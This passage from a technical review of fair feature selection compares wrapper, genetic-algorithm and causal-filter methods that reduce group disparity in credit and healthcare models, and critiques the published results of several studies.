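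If the disparity stays the same, so does the accuracy, and the loss of accuracy is never more than w′ times the reduction in disparity. In the bank's example, moving from w = 0 to w = 0.5 lowers accuracy by 0.03, and the upper bound is 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06. At w = 4, though, the bound is very loose, and AUC could fall by four points for each point of reduction in disparity. The proof also assumes an exhaustive search and applies only to the data used for scoring. A greedy search may miss the best subset, and on new borrowers the accuracy may fall without any reduction in disparity.

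A healthcare study used a similar score with a cheaper search. Zawad and Washington (2024), in *Evaluating Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, ranked the features separately for men and women by six methods and averaged the ranks. They then added features in that order, trained a logistic regression at each step, and kept the set with the highest value of

0.5 × balanced accuracy + 0.5 × (1 − |1 − disparate impact ratio|).

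Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy among people with the condition and among people without it. Up to a constant, this score is the same as a penalty with w = 1. The baseline was a set of the same size chosen by correlation:

| Task | Records | Balanced accuracy, baseline → fair | Disparate impact ratio, baseline → fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease from typing | 83 | 0.83 → 0.76 | 1.18 → 0.98 |
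| Grade of brain tumour | 839 | 0.76 → 0.88 | 1.31 → 1.17 |
| Coronary artery disease | 6,611 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.82 → 0.86 |

The ratio moved closer to 1 each time, and balanced accuracy rose in two cases out of three. The fairness term is unlikely to have caused the rise, because the same search, scoring the same feature sets on balanced accuracy alone, would have found one at least as accurate on the validation data. The 12-point gain on brain tumours more likely means that the correlation baseline was poor. To find how much the fairness term reduces accuracy, one would have to run the same search with its weight at zero. The Parkinson's result is very uncertain, since it comes from 83 people and the baseline ratio has a standard deviation of 0.40.

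Adding features in a fixed order means scoring only n subsets for n features, but no feature can be skipped. A proxy ranked third will be in every subset of three or more features.

Simões and Correia (2026), in *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, ran the same search with and without a fairness term. AutoML software builds a whole prediction system automatically, and theirs chooses the features, the training records and the type of model. With the fairness term, the search minimises 0.8 × prediction error + 0.2 × unfairness, which is equivalent to w = 0.25. They worried that the search might achieve "fairness" by choosing a model that predicts the negative class for everyone, so they included the true positive rate in the error term.

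Across three datasets, the fairness measures improved by 14.5% on average and the performance measures worsened by 9.4%, but results varied widely. On a credit-card dataset, the demographic parity difference fell from 0.49 to 0.34, but the true positive rate also fell, from 0.37 to 0.26, so the model missed nearly three quarters of the positive cases. On Adult, the parity difference fell by only 4%. One of the three fairness measures, which compares how well the model ranks people in different groups, got worse on two of the datasets. The experiment cannot show how much of these changes came from feature selection, because the search with the fairness term also used 35% fewer training records and often chose a different type of model.

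### Searching under declared constraints

Limits create a difficulty for greedy search. If every subset within reach breaks a limit, the search needs some way of telling which one is nearest to satisfying it. Neutatz and colleagues solve this by adding up the squared shortfalls:

distance = Σ (value achieved − value required)²,

where the sum runs over the constraints that the subset violates. Suppose the bank requires an accuracy of at least 0.79 and a disparity of at most 0.15. None of its seven subsets meets both conditions. HI misses the first by 0.01, a distance of 0.0001, and HIP misses the second by 0.07, a distance of 0.0049. The search therefore moves towards HI, although it will eventually report failure. Once the distance reaches zero, the search can go on to maximise accuracy within the limits.

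Neutatz and colleagues used this distance to compare 16 search strategies on 19 datasets with three classifiers. They generated 3,318 scenarios at random. Each had a time limit of between ten seconds and three hours and a minimum F1 score, a measure of accuracy that suits data in which one label is rare. Some scenarios also limited the gap in true positive rates to somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Others restricted the number of features or set requirements for privacy or for robustness against manipulated inputs. A strategy succeeded if it found a subset that met every constraint on the validation data and again on the test data. The table gives success rates for five approaches, counting only scenarios that at least one strategy solved:

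| Strategy | All datasets | Adult | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, no selection | 21% | 63% | 10% |
| Backward elimination | 28% | 63% | 14% |
| Forward selection | 58% | 0% | 88% |
| Floating forward selection | 59% | 0% | 94% |
| Ranking by association with the label | 57% | 95% | 51% |

Selecting features helps, but the best strategy depends on the data. Floating forward selection solved nearly all the German Credit scenarios but none on Adult. Backward elimination did no better on Adult than using every feature, which suggests that its successes there came from the full set it started with. Another strategy ranks features once, by a statistic that ignores fairness, and searches only for the best cut-off. It was fast and did well on Adult overall. In a separate experiment on Adult, however, meeting the strictest fairness limits mostly required searches that could remove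 particular features regardless of their rank.

Forward selection solved 71% of the scenarios with a fairness constraint, and backward elimination solved 29%. Every success rate in that comparison is a multiple of one seventh, so the comparison may include very few scenarios.

In 14% of the scenarios that no strategy solved, exhaustive search had tried every feature subset, so no subset could have met the constraints. On the Adult dataset, no strategy met a required F1 score above 0.63.

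Neutatz and colleagues also trained other classifiers on feature subsets that floating forward selection had found for logistic regression. The fairness constraint still held in 95% of cases with decision trees, 81% with support vector machines and 79% with naive Bayes. A bank that changes its model can therefore often keep its features, but it should measure the disparity again.

### Measuring the effect of a single feature

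Instead of searching, one can ask how much each feature contributes to the disparity and remove the worst. Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, propose two ways of measuring this. The occlusion score of feature j is

disparity of a model trained without j − disparity of a model trained with all features.

A negative score means that removing the feature reduces the disparity. In the bank's example, postcode scores 0.10 − 0.22 = −0.12, income +0.02 and history +0.06. The permutation score is similar, but it keeps the column and shuffles its values among people before retraining, which breaks the link between the feature and the outcome. Computing either score for n features requires training n + 1 models.

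*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), which concerns parole decisions, also shuffles one feature at a time, but it starts from a given model and averages the change in fairness over repeated shuffles. Because the model is not retrained, the average reflects only how the existing model uses the feature.

Little and colleagues first checked their scores on simulated data with ten features. Five of the features affected the outcome, and two of those five were also related to the protected attribute. Both scores were strongly negative for those two. For real data, they used a shortcut called minipatch learning, training 2,000 small models, each on a random fifth of the records and a random fifth of the features. To score a feature, they compared the average disparity of the models that lacked it with the average of all the models. On the Adult dataset, "husband"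 had the most negative score. Weekly working hours also increased the disparity, but removing them would make the model less accurate.

Despite the result for "husband", deleting that one column might not reduce the bank's disparity, because a model retrained on all the remaining columns could recover it exactly. Adult has six relationship values, so after one-hot encoding, a person with "no" in the other five columns must be a husband. The shortcut hides this problem because a random fifth of the features almost never includes all five other relationship columns. On German Credit, the paper finds that loan duration and loan amount are both predictive and fair with respect to gender, but that dataset does not record sex reliably.

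Atif and Giudici retrain the model without each feature in turn, then test whether the remaining disparity could be due to chance. Their measure compares how prediction errors are distributed between groups, and they apply it to American mortgage applications with four types of model. All four models were unfair by this test, and they concluded from the removal results that no single predictor was responsible. They cite Hurlin and colleagues (2026), who found in credit scoring that removing a variable and re-estimating the model does not necessarily restore fairness, partly because correlated variables take its place.

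### Why single-feature scores fail when features interact

Consider two features that are interchangeable proxies, like two copies of the same column, and two others that reveal the group only in combination. Suppose the disparities are as follows:

| | Neither feature | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable proxies | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Joint proxy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

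Removing either of the interchangeable proxies changes nothing, so both have an occlusion score of 0 and look harmless. Each feature in the joint proxy has a score of −0.20. A bank that removed every feature with a negative score would delete both, although deleting one would be enough.

Backward elimination has the same weakness as the occlusion score. Removing just one of two interchangeable proxies changes neither accuracy nor disparity, so the search can stop with both still in the model. Forward selection tests the first proxy before the second is in the model. Adding it raises disparity by 0.20, so the search can leave both out.

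Shapley values, a common alternative from game theory, average the effect of adding a feature over every possible order of adding the features. In the bank's example, they divide the total disparity of 0.22 into 0.197 for postcode, 0.037 for income and −0.013 for history. Income thus appears to increase the disparity slightly, although removing it from the full set raises the disparity from 0.22 to 0.24. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) uses a family of such values to divide the true positive rates of men and women among the features, and finds systematic differences between the sexes with every member of the family.

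Shapley values do detect interchangeable proxies, giving each of them 0.10, but they also give 0.10 to each half of the joint proxy. Removing one feature leaves the disparity unchanged in the first case and eliminates it in the second, but a single number for each feature cannot distinguish the two cases. Little and colleagues suggest shuffling several features together when they are known to be correlated, and leave interactions to future work. Even testing every pair means training 91 extra models for 14 features and 5,778 for the 108 encoded features of Adult, and a proxy may consist of more than two features.

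## Genetic algorithms that search for accurate and fair feature subsets

A genetic algorithm scores whole subsets of features, typically 40 to 100 subsets at a time, and combines the better ones to make new subsets. It doesn't need to score features individually. The search also produces many scored subsets, so a bank using it can compare several compromises between accuracy and disparity before choosing one.

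### How the search works

The algorithm writes each subset as a string of bits, one per feature, with 1 for "use it" and 0 for "leave it out". If the order is repayment history, income, postcode, then HI is 110 and the full set is 111. A run goes like this:

1. The algorithm generates a population of random strings.
2. For each string, it trains a classifier on the features marked 1 and measures accuracy and disparity, as any wrapper does.
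3. It selects parents, giving better strings a better chance. In tournament selection, it draws two strings at random and keeps the better one.
4. It combines pairs of parents, a step called crossover. In uniform crossover, each bit of a child comes from either parent with equal probability.
5. It mutates the children by flipping each bit with a small probability, often 5%.
6. The children replace the old population, and steps 2 to 5 repeat for a fixed number of generations. Many algorithms also copy the best string across unchanged, which is called elitism.

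Suppose the parents are 110 and 011. Both include income, so both children will too. If one child takes history from the first parent and postcode from the second, it becomes 111, and the other child gets the remaining bits, 010. Crossover alone cannot bring back a feature that every string in the population lacks, so the algorithm also needs mutation.

A genetic algorithm's selection rule affects how much it reduces discrimination. *Towards Fairness and Privacy* (2024) used genetic algorithms to alter training data, not to choose features, and compared three selection rules on Adult, COMPAS and a bank-marketing dataset. Elitist selection consistently reduced discrimination the most, and tournament selection came second.

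### Why a population helps with interacting features

Suppose two features predict repayment only in combination. Forward selection may never select them, because adding either alone brings no gain. A genetic algorithm could start with 100 random strings, in which the probability of including any given feature rises steadily from 10% in the first string to 50% in the last. On average, about ten of these strings contain both features. They score better than similar strings without the pair, so they tend to have more children.

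Interchangeable proxies, which can make backward elimination fail, are also less of a problem. About half of the random strings contain neither of two such proxies, and the algorithm can immediately measure the lower disparity of those strings.

This advantage has limits. If one parent has both features of a useful pair and the other has neither, a child inherits the whole pair only a quarter of the time. Larger combinations are also rare at the start, when fewer than one string in 100, on average, would contain a given set of five features. *MOELIGA* (Vignolo and Gerard, 2026), a paper on feature selection without a fairness objective, notes that filters and other simple methods often match or outperform a plain genetic algorithm.

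### Pareto ranking

A genetic algorithm can compare feature subsets by using a penalty to combine accuracy and disparity into one score, but many genetic algorithms use Pareto dominance instead. One subset dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the subsets that no other subset dominates.

In the bank's three-feature example, the front consists of H (accuracy 0.74, disparity 0.06), HI (0.78, 0.10) and HIP (0.81, 0.22). History with postcode isn't on it, because HIP is more accurate (0.81 against 0.80) and has a lower disparity (0.22 against 0.24). A model with no features (0.60, 0) would also be on the front if the search allowed it, since no other model has a disparity that low.

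The most widely used algorithm of this kind is NSGA-II (Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II), which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002. It finds the front, sets it aside, finds the front of what remains, and so on. In the example, the ranking after H, HI and HIP is:

- I and HP
- IP
- P

NSGA-II pools parents and children and fills the next generation front by front, starting with the best. If only part of a front fits, it keeps the subsets farthest from their neighbours on the front, so that the survivors cover the whole range of trade-offs between accuracy and disparity. It gives priority to the two ends of the front, the most accurate subset and the one with the least disparity.

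Pareto ranking can keep compromises that a penalty would miss. If HI's accuracy were only 0.75, no penalty weight would select it, but it would still be on the front. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives this as a reason for using evolutionary methods on fairness problems, but adds that these methods scale poorly to large neural networks. The bank still has to choose one subset from the front.

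### A Pareto search on German Credit and Adult

Ur Rehman, Nadeem and Malik (2022), in *Fair Feature Subset Selection using Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, applied NSGA-II to fair feature selection. Their two objectives were the demographic parity difference between men and women and the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of positive predictions that are right and recall is another name for the true positive rate. They used German Credit and Adult with three classifiers: logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM) and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The table shows the two ends of each front.

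| Dataset | Classifier | Best F1 (disparity) | Lowest disparity (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 0.86 (0.09) | 0.00 (0.82) |
| German Credit | XGBoost | 0.86 (0.06) | 0.0007 (0.81) |
| German Credit | SVM | 0.86 (0.045) | 0.00 (0.82) |
| Adult | Logistic regression | 0.47 (0.11) | 0.009 (0.12) |
| Adult | XGBoost | 0.72 (0.18) | 0.0007 (0.0012) |
| Adult | SVM | 0.56 (0.18) | 0.0003 (0.0004) |

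On German Credit, the bank can apparently eliminate the disparity and lose only 0.04 of F1, but the "fairest" logistic regression and SVM models very probably do this by approving everyone. Because 70% of the people in that dataset are good risks, a model that approves everyone has a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1, an F1 score of 2 × 0.7 / 1.7 = 0.82 and a disparity of exactly 0. The two "fairest" models have these same scores.

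On Adult, where the favourable label is rare, the fairest models go to the opposite extreme. XGBoost, with an F1 score of 0.0012, predicts a low income for almost everyone and identifies fewer than one in a thousand of the people who earn above $50,000. This treats men and women equally in a sense, but the model is useless.

Ur Rehman and colleagues also ran a plain genetic algorithm that minimised only disparity and always kept gender as an input. It ended at much the same extremes. On Adult, all three classifiers reached 76% accuracy, the same as predicting a low income for everyone.

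The study shows that NSGA-II can find a range of trade-offs between F1 and disparity, and its plots show F1 falling as disparity falls. It doesn't show that the fairest solutions are usable. Ur Rehman and colleagues don't describe a test set separate from the hold-out data used to guide the search, so even the better scores may be optimistic.

### Lexicographic selection

A bank that cares most about accuracy has little use for a model that refuses everyone, and a search that keeps such models wastes time on them. Brookhouse and Freitas, in *Fair Feature Selection with a Lexicographic Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithm* (2022), therefore rank subsets lexicographically. They compare two subsets on accuracy first, and on fairness only if their accuracies differ by no more than a small tolerance ε.

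In the bank's example, HIP is the most accurate subset, at 0.81. With ε = 0.01, only HP (0.80) is close enough to count as tied. HIP has the lower disparity, so the bank keeps all three features. With ε = 0.03, HI (0.78) also qualifies, and the bank chooses it because it has the lowest disparity, 0.10. With ε = 0.07, the bank chooses H.

The tolerance is thus the most accuracy the bank would give up for any improvement in fairness, however small. Brookhouse and Freitas argue that people find it easier to rank objectives and choose a small tolerance than to choose a weight. But the tolerance matters as much as a weight, and a bank that sets it at 0.01 will not learn that a tolerance of 0.03 would have more than halved its disparity.

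Comparing subsets two at a time can also give circular results. With ε = 0.04, HI beats HIP because they tie on accuracy and HI is fairer. H beats HI for the same reason. But HIP beats H because it is more accurate by 0.07. Comparing every subset with the most accurate one avoids the circle and selects HI.

### LGAFFS

Brookhouse and Freitas named their algorithm LGAFFS (Lexicographic Genetic Algorithm for Fair Feature Selection). For accuracy, they use the geometric mean of the true positive and true negative rates:

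G = √(true positive rate × true negative rate).

A model that approves everyone has a true negative rate of 0, and one that refuses everyone has a true positive rate of 0. Both have G = 0, so neither can rank best on this measure the way they could in the NSGA-II study.

LGAFFS uses four fairness measures, all scaled so that 1 is best. Three are each 1 minus the gap between groups in approval rates, false positive rates or false negative rates. The fourth, consistency, measures individual fairness and falls when a person's prediction differs from the predictions for the most similar people in the data.

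Brookhouse and Freitas saw no good reason to rank one fairness measure above another, so they use all 24 possible orderings of the four measures. When two subsets tie on accuracy, the algorithm checks the measures in each ordering in turn until it finds one on which the subsets differ by more than 0.01, and the better subset wins that ordering. The subset with more wins is considered fairer. If both have the same number of wins, the algorithm selects the more accurate subset.

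Comparing two subsets under all 24 orderings amounts to counting the measures on which each is better by more than 0.01. Suppose one subset is better by that margin on approval rates and consistency, the other is better on false positives, and they tie on false negatives. Each of the three measures that differ comes before the other two in 8 of the 24 orderings, so the first subset wins 16 to 8. The size of a difference doesn't count once it exceeds 0.01, so a subset that is better by 0.02 on two measures beats one that is better by 0.30 on a third.

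The votes aren't independent either. Across the LGAFFS results, the scores for approval rates and false negatives had a correlation of 0.71, so a subset that wins one of these votes will often win the other. Consistency and false positive balance had a correlation of −0.59, so subsets that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other.

LGAFFS starts from the kind of population described above, with inclusion probabilities between 10% and 50%. If every feature had the same probability in every string, nearly all the initial subsets would be similar in size. In each generation, the algorithm shortlists the strings within 0.01 of the best G, ranks them for fairness under each ordering, and copies the one with the best average rank unchanged into the next generation. It copies the most accurate string instead if the best average rank isn't clearly better than that string's.

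With 100 strings, 50 generations and three-fold cross-validation, one run trains 15,000 random forests (collections of decision trees that vote). This is hard to justify for Adult, where testing all 16,383 subsets would take 49,149 forests, about three times as many, and would not risk missing the best subset. A genetic algorithm makes more sense for Communities and Crime, a dataset on American communities with 128 features and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ subsets.

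### Results on 21 problems

Brookhouse and Freitas tested LGAFFS on seven datasets, several with more than one protected attribute, giving 21 dataset-attribute pairs. They compared LGAFFS with using all the features and with forward selection that maximised G and ignored fairness. For each measure, they used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the 21 differences favoured one method by more than chance would explain.

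| Measure | Against all features: wins (p) | Against forward selection: wins (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (G) | 10 of 21 (0.94) | 12 of 21 (0.17) |
| Approval rates | 13 (0.063) | 15 (0.006) |
| Consistency | 6 (0.073) | 16 (0.059) |
| False positive balance | 15 (0.009) | 15 (0.042) |
| False negative balance | 13 (0.18) | 15 (0.030) |

Compared with the full feature set, accuracy did not differ significantly, and one of the four fairness measures improved significantly. Consistency was worse on 15 of the 21 pairs, so the gains for groups may have come partly from treating similar people less alike. Compared with forward selection, three fairness measures improved significantly. Only one improvement in each comparison remains significant if the threshold is lowered to p < 0.0125 to correct for testing four fairness measures.

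LGAFFS optimised for fairness and forward selection did not, so the difference in their results could come entirely from the objective rather than the search method. Showing that a genetic algorithm searches better would require a comparison with a fairness-aware version of forward selection, which Brookhouse and Freitas suggest as future work.

Twelve of the 21 pairs come from two small datasets on school students, one with 396 records for mathematics and one with 650 for Portuguese. The "protected attributes" there include weekend drinking and being in a romantic relationship. The same students and exam results appear six times in each case, so the 21 differences are far from independent. The nine other pairs look quite different:

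| Dataset and attribute | G, all features → LGAFFS | Approval gap, all features → LGAFFS |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, age | 0.760 → 0.648 | 0.24 → 0.15 |
| Adult, race | 0.763 → 0.741 | 0.10 → 0.06 |
| Adult, sex | 0.762 → 0.742 | 0.18 → 0.15 |
| German Credit, age | 0.577 → 0.590 | 0.16 → 0.06 |
| German Credit, gender | 0.564 → 0.604 | 0.09 → 0.06 |
| Communities and Crime, race | 0.842 → 0.830 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
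| Credit card default, sex | 0.591 → 0.590 | 0.03 → 0.02 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.752 → 0.731 | 0.23 → 0.17 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.752 → 0.711 | 0.08 → 0.06 |

The approval gap shrank in all nine cases, from 0.17 to 0.12 on average, but G fell in seven of them, and its average over all nine fell by 0.02. On the student data, G rose slightly on average, but the gap shrank in only four of the twelve cases. Averaged over all 21 pairs, G fell only from 0.786 to 0.782, so the loss of accuracy almost disappears.

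Adult with age is the extreme case, with G falling by 0.11. If the true negative rate were 0.93 both before and after, the share of high earners the model identifies would have dropped from 62% to 45%. All four fairness measures improved, and the gap between age groups in false negative rates fell from 0.36 to 0.08. Some banks might accept that trade-off, but it isn't what one would expect from an algorithm that puts accuracy first with a tolerance of 0.01.

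The choice of protected attribute shouldn't affect how accurate a given subset is. In the runs for race and sex, LGAFFS found subsets of the same Adult data with a G of about 0.74, which should easily have won a tournament against a subset at 0.65. The run for age must have missed such subsets or lost them. One possible reason is that the algorithm copies only one string unchanged into the next generation, and that string can be up to 0.01 less accurate than the best. If the most accurate string disappears, the next generation starts with slightly lower accuracy, and these losses can add up over 50 generations. Brookhouse and Freitas do not discuss this case.

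### Lexicographic against Pareto

In 2023, Brookhouse and Freitas compared LGAFFS with a Pareto version, which they adapted from the algorithm of Ur Rehman and colleagues. Both versions used G, the four fairness measures, the same starting method and random forests. The Pareto version used the plain average of the four fairness measures as its second objective. Because the Pareto version returns a front of subsets, they picked one subset from each front using the lexicographic rule, which considers accuracy first.

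LGAFFS had the higher G on 18 of the 21 pairs and the Pareto version on 3 (p = 0.00128). None of the fairness measures differed significantly, and on each of them LGAFFS was better on 11 pairs and the Pareto version on 10. Brookhouse and Freitas suggest that LGAFFS did better because it concentrated on one part of the Pareto front, while the Pareto version spread its search over the whole front.

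They also made a comparison that gives accuracy no priority, counting how many subsets on each Pareto front the LGAFFS subset dominated and how many dominated it. The first count was higher on 18 of the 21 pairs, though in nearly every case most subsets on the front fell into neither count. On Adult with age, 71% of the front was at least as accurate as the LGAFFS subset, which is more evidence that the LGAFFS run ended at a poor solution.

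The published table has an error that could affect the paired tests. It repeats the LGAFFS figures from the 2022 paper in their original order but lists the row labels in a different order, so ten of the 21 rows pair a Pareto result for one attribute with an LGAFFS result for another. The LGAFFS figures for race and sex are swapped on Adult, and four rows are mismatched in each student dataset. Pairing the rows by their 2022 labels does not change the conclusion, since it gives the same 18 wins to 3 (p of about 0.0015) and still no significant difference in fairness.

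A second irregularity, which is harder to correct, is that the Pareto figures appear to come from a single test fold, while the LGAFFS figures are averages over ten folds (except on Adult). A fold of the mathematics data has about 40 students. If the consistency measure uses five neighbours per student, its value for one fold must be a multiple of 1/200. All six Pareto values are multiples of 1/200 (0.820, 0.835, 0.790 and so on), but the LGAFFS values are not. Results from a single fold of 40 students are very noisy. For example, the Pareto version's G on this dataset is 0.45 when the attribute is weekday drinking and between 0.84 and 0.92 for the other five attributes, although the exam result to predict is the same each time. The accuracy advantage of LGAFFS may well be real, since it also appears on Adult for race and sex, but it is less certain than the p-value implies.

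Neither version deals well with a long list of fairness measures. Brookhouse and Freitas point out that measures at the bottom of a lexicographic list would hardly influence the search, while a Pareto front can become unmanageably large as objectives are added. To handle many measures, the algorithm in Zhang, Liu and Yao's *Fairness-aware Multiobjective Evolutionary Learning* (2024) tracks 25 of them but optimises only a few representative ones at a time, reselecting these in each generation. It evolves neural network weights, not feature subsets, but a wrapper could use the same idea.

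### Newer genetic searches

Njoku, Abelló and colleagues (2025) use a genetic algorithm to search for feature subsets, optimising model complexity, performance and fairness together. Much of the other work from 2025 and 2026 that applies genetic algorithms to fairness evolves something other than a feature subset.

d'Aloisio and Moussa (2026), in *FairRF*, use NSGA-II to choose the settings of a random forest and a percentage of training records in which to flip the protected attribute, so that a man becomes a woman or the reverse. The two objectives are accuracy and the demographic parity difference. They tested the method against 26 alternatives on 11 combinations of dataset and attribute, and it significantly improved the fairness of ordinary classifiers while largely preserving their predictions.

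Flipping a share n of the values multiplies the attribute's covariance with the label by 1 − 2n. At 50%, the column is pure noise. At 100%, the forest learns the relationship backwards. Because the method doesn't change the test records, any advantage the forest gave men now goes to women. This can offset the effect of proxies, but the proxies stay in the model. Unlike feature selection, the method also requires a bank to know each applicant's sex when making decisions.

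*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) uses a genetic algorithm to evolve the weights of training records, with one weight for each combination of protected group and label. With two groups and two labels, the algorithm searches for only four numbers, however many features the data has. According to the paper's title, how well this works depends on the fairness objective. In *Multi-Objective Approach to Balance Fairness and Accuracy*, Irfan, Loughran and colleagues (2025) evolve causal diagrams instead. *GESD* (2026) adds to NSGA-II a third objective, which measures how much the explanations of a model's decisions differ between groups.

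Work on feature selection without a fairness objective has produced better search methods that a fair wrapper could borrow. In MOELIGA, Vignolo and Gerard take the best strings in each generation and run a smaller genetic algorithm on each, using only the features that string already contains. This helps remove features that were included by chance. They also score each string on several random splits of the data, so that a subset can't score well because of one lucky split. On 14 datasets, MOELIGA found smaller subsets than 11 other methods, with similar or better accuracy.

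Even a good search may not show which features cause a disparity. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026), a medical study that did not examine fairness, used NSGA-II to select between 468 and 534 features from a larger set, depending on the model. The selected subsets scored better in cross-validation than the full set. But among the 50 best subsets for each model, the average overlap between two subsets (the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either) was only 0.41 to 0.45. With that much overlap, two subsets of 500 features share about 300. The overlap between random subsets was about 0.3.

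For the bank, the winning subset from a single run is therefore weak evidence about any particular feature. If postcode is missing, it may be a harmful proxy, or the search may have dropped it by chance and found another subset that scores about as well. The bank would learn more by running the search several times and counting how often postcode appears in the best subsets.

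## Fair feature selection without training a classifier for each subset

Filters and embedded methods avoid training a classifier for every subset, which is a wrapper's main computational burden. A filter also lets the bank choose its model later. But a filter works without any lending decisions, so it cannot measure the gap in approval rates, and the bank has to infer from the data that the gap will be small.

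Ordinary filters ignore the protected attribute and can make a classifier either more or less fair. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) reports that one common filter, which keeps the k highest-scoring features, changed the equalized-odds gap on the Adult dataset by amounts ranging from −0.08 to +0.23. Fair filters therefore also test how each feature relates to the protected attribute.

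### SeqSel

The best-known fair filter comes from Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*. The user first lists the admissible features, meaning those through which the protected attribute may legitimately affect the outcome. Call this set M. A classifier is causally fair if

P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(M = m)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = b), do(M = m))

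for every prediction y and all values m. In words, changing people's group while holding the admissible features fixed leaves the predictions as they were. The aim is to find the largest set of other features that the bank can add without breaking this condition.

The algorithm, SeqSel, does this with conditional independence tests, which check whether two variables are still related once a third is known. It has two phases:

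1. Admit a feature if it is independent of the protected attribute, given some subset of the admissible features (which may be empty).
2. Admit a remaining feature if it is independent of the label, given the admissible features and everything from phase 1.

Features from the first phase add no information about the group. Those from the second phase do, but the best possible classifier would not use them because they add nothing to the prediction.

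Suppose the bank's data follow this causal graph, and the bank treats loan duration as admissible:

- race → loan duration → monthly instalment → repayment
- race → postcode → repayment
- race → surname
- years in present job → repayment

Years in the job are independent of race, so SeqSel admits them in phase 1. The instalment is related to race only through the duration of the loan. Among people with loans of equal duration, it is independent of race, so SeqSel admits it too. Postcode and surname both fail phase 1. In phase 2, postcode fails again because it affects repayment. Surname has no effect on repayment, but it also fails because it predicts race, race predicts postcode, and postcode predicts repayment. If postcode did not affect repayment, SeqSel would admit both.

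SeqSel does not need to know the graph, but its guarantee depends on strong assumptions. One is faithfulness, which means that variables connected in the graph never look independent by coincidence. This assumption rules out two yes-or-no features that reveal the group only in combination. SeqSel would test such features one at a time and admit both.

The second phase also assumes that the classifier makes the best possible use of its inputs, since a less than ideal classifier may use features it should ignore. Galhotra and colleagues found that several features from the second phase did contribute to their classifiers' predictions. They present this as a benefit for accuracy, but these features carry information about the group, so the guarantee no longer covers the resulting model.

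### Group testing

SeqSel tests every feature separately. With many features this produces false alarms, because a test at a significance threshold of 0.01 wrongly rejects about one in a hundred independent features. A second algorithm, GrpSel, tests all the candidates together. If they are jointly independent of the protected attribute, it admits them all. Otherwise it splits them in half at random and repeats the test on each half.

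With 16 candidate features, one of them a proxy, and no admissible features, SeqSel needs 16 tests in its first phase. GrpSel needs nine: one for the whole group and two at each of four rounds of splitting. With n features and k proxies, the number of tests GrpSel needs grows roughly as k log n instead of n. GrpSel loses this advantage when proxies are common. If all 16 features were proxies, it would need 31 tests.

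In a simulation with 1,000 records and 1,000 features, SeqSel wrongly dropped about 47 features that were independent of the protected attribute, and GrpSel dropped fewer than five. Wrongly admitting a dependent feature is worse for fairness. Both algorithms can do this because they admit a feature when a test fails to find a dependence, and with few records a test can easily miss one. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025), which estimates the same kind of conditional dependence, warns that low rejection rates do not establish independence. Wrong admissions are more likely when the list of admissible features is long, because a feature needs to pass with only one subset of the list, and even four features have 16 subsets.

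### Results for SeqSel and GrpSel

Galhotra and colleagues tested both algorithms on four datasets, including MEPS, an American survey of medical spending, where the task was to predict hospital visits. They also built new features from the existing ones, which is why the numbers of tests are so high. The third column of the table gives the mutual information between the label or prediction and the protected attribute, conditional on the admissible features. It is zero if, among people with the same admissible features, knowing the label or prediction doesn't help predict the group.

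| Dataset, protected attribute | Admissible features | Information about the group: true label → predictions | Tests: SeqSel → GrpSel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS, race | Arthritis diagnosis | 0.015 → 0 | 343 → 247 |
| MEPS, race | Arthritis diagnosis, mental health | 0.014 → 0 | 420 → 390 |
| German Credit, age | Account status | 0.018 → 0.002 | 525 → 81 |
| COMPAS, race | Prior convictions, age, severity of charge | 0.01 → 0 | 257 → 83 |
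| Adult, gender | Working hours, occupation, age, education | 0.03 → 0.01 | 125 → 23 |

A logistic regression on all the features was the most accurate and had the largest equalized-odds gap. One that used only the admissible features was fair but much less accurate. Models trained on the features that SeqSel and GrpSel selected were nearly as fair as the admissible-only model and only slightly less accurate than the model with all the features. Their accuracy was 0.83 to 0.84 on MEPS and 0.73 to 0.76 on German Credit, depending on the significance threshold.

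Selection took less than ten minutes on every real dataset, and training one classifier took about a minute. At that rate, a wrapper that trains 525 classifiers would need almost nine hours.

On COMPAS the causal measure was zero, but a gap in equalized odds remained, which Galhotra and colleagues attribute to an admissible feature that was correlated with race. The algorithm worked as designed, since it takes the admissible list as given and counts any disparity that passes through prior convictions as legitimate. The same could happen on Adult, where the list includes occupation, one of the features most informative about sex. A bank can therefore get a perfect causal score without narrowing its approval gap.

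### Information-theoretic scores

Khodadadian, Nafea and colleagues (2021), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection*, give each subset of features two separate scores. The accuracy score of a subset S is

I(Y; X_S | A, all other features),

the information about the label that would be lost if the bank deleted the subset and kept everything else. Like the occlusion score, it gives zero to each of two identical features. Two features that predict the label only in combination both score high, although a filter that ranks features by correlation would miss them.

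The discrimination score is a product of three terms:

SI(Y; X_S, A) × I(X_S; A) × I(X_S; A | Y).

The first is the information about the label that the subset and the protected attribute share. The second is how much the subset reveals about the group, and the third is how much it reveals about the group among people with the same label. If any of the three is zero, so is the score. A feature that identifies the group perfectly but has no relation to the label therefore counts as harmless.

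Khodadadian and colleagues then use Shapley values to turn the subset scores into one accuracy value and one discrimination value per feature. Each feature's final score is accuracy − α × discrimination, a penalty like the one in a wrapper. They applied this method to 5,334 COMPAS records with race as the protected attribute. The last column below, calculated from their values, shows the α above which a feature's score turns negative.

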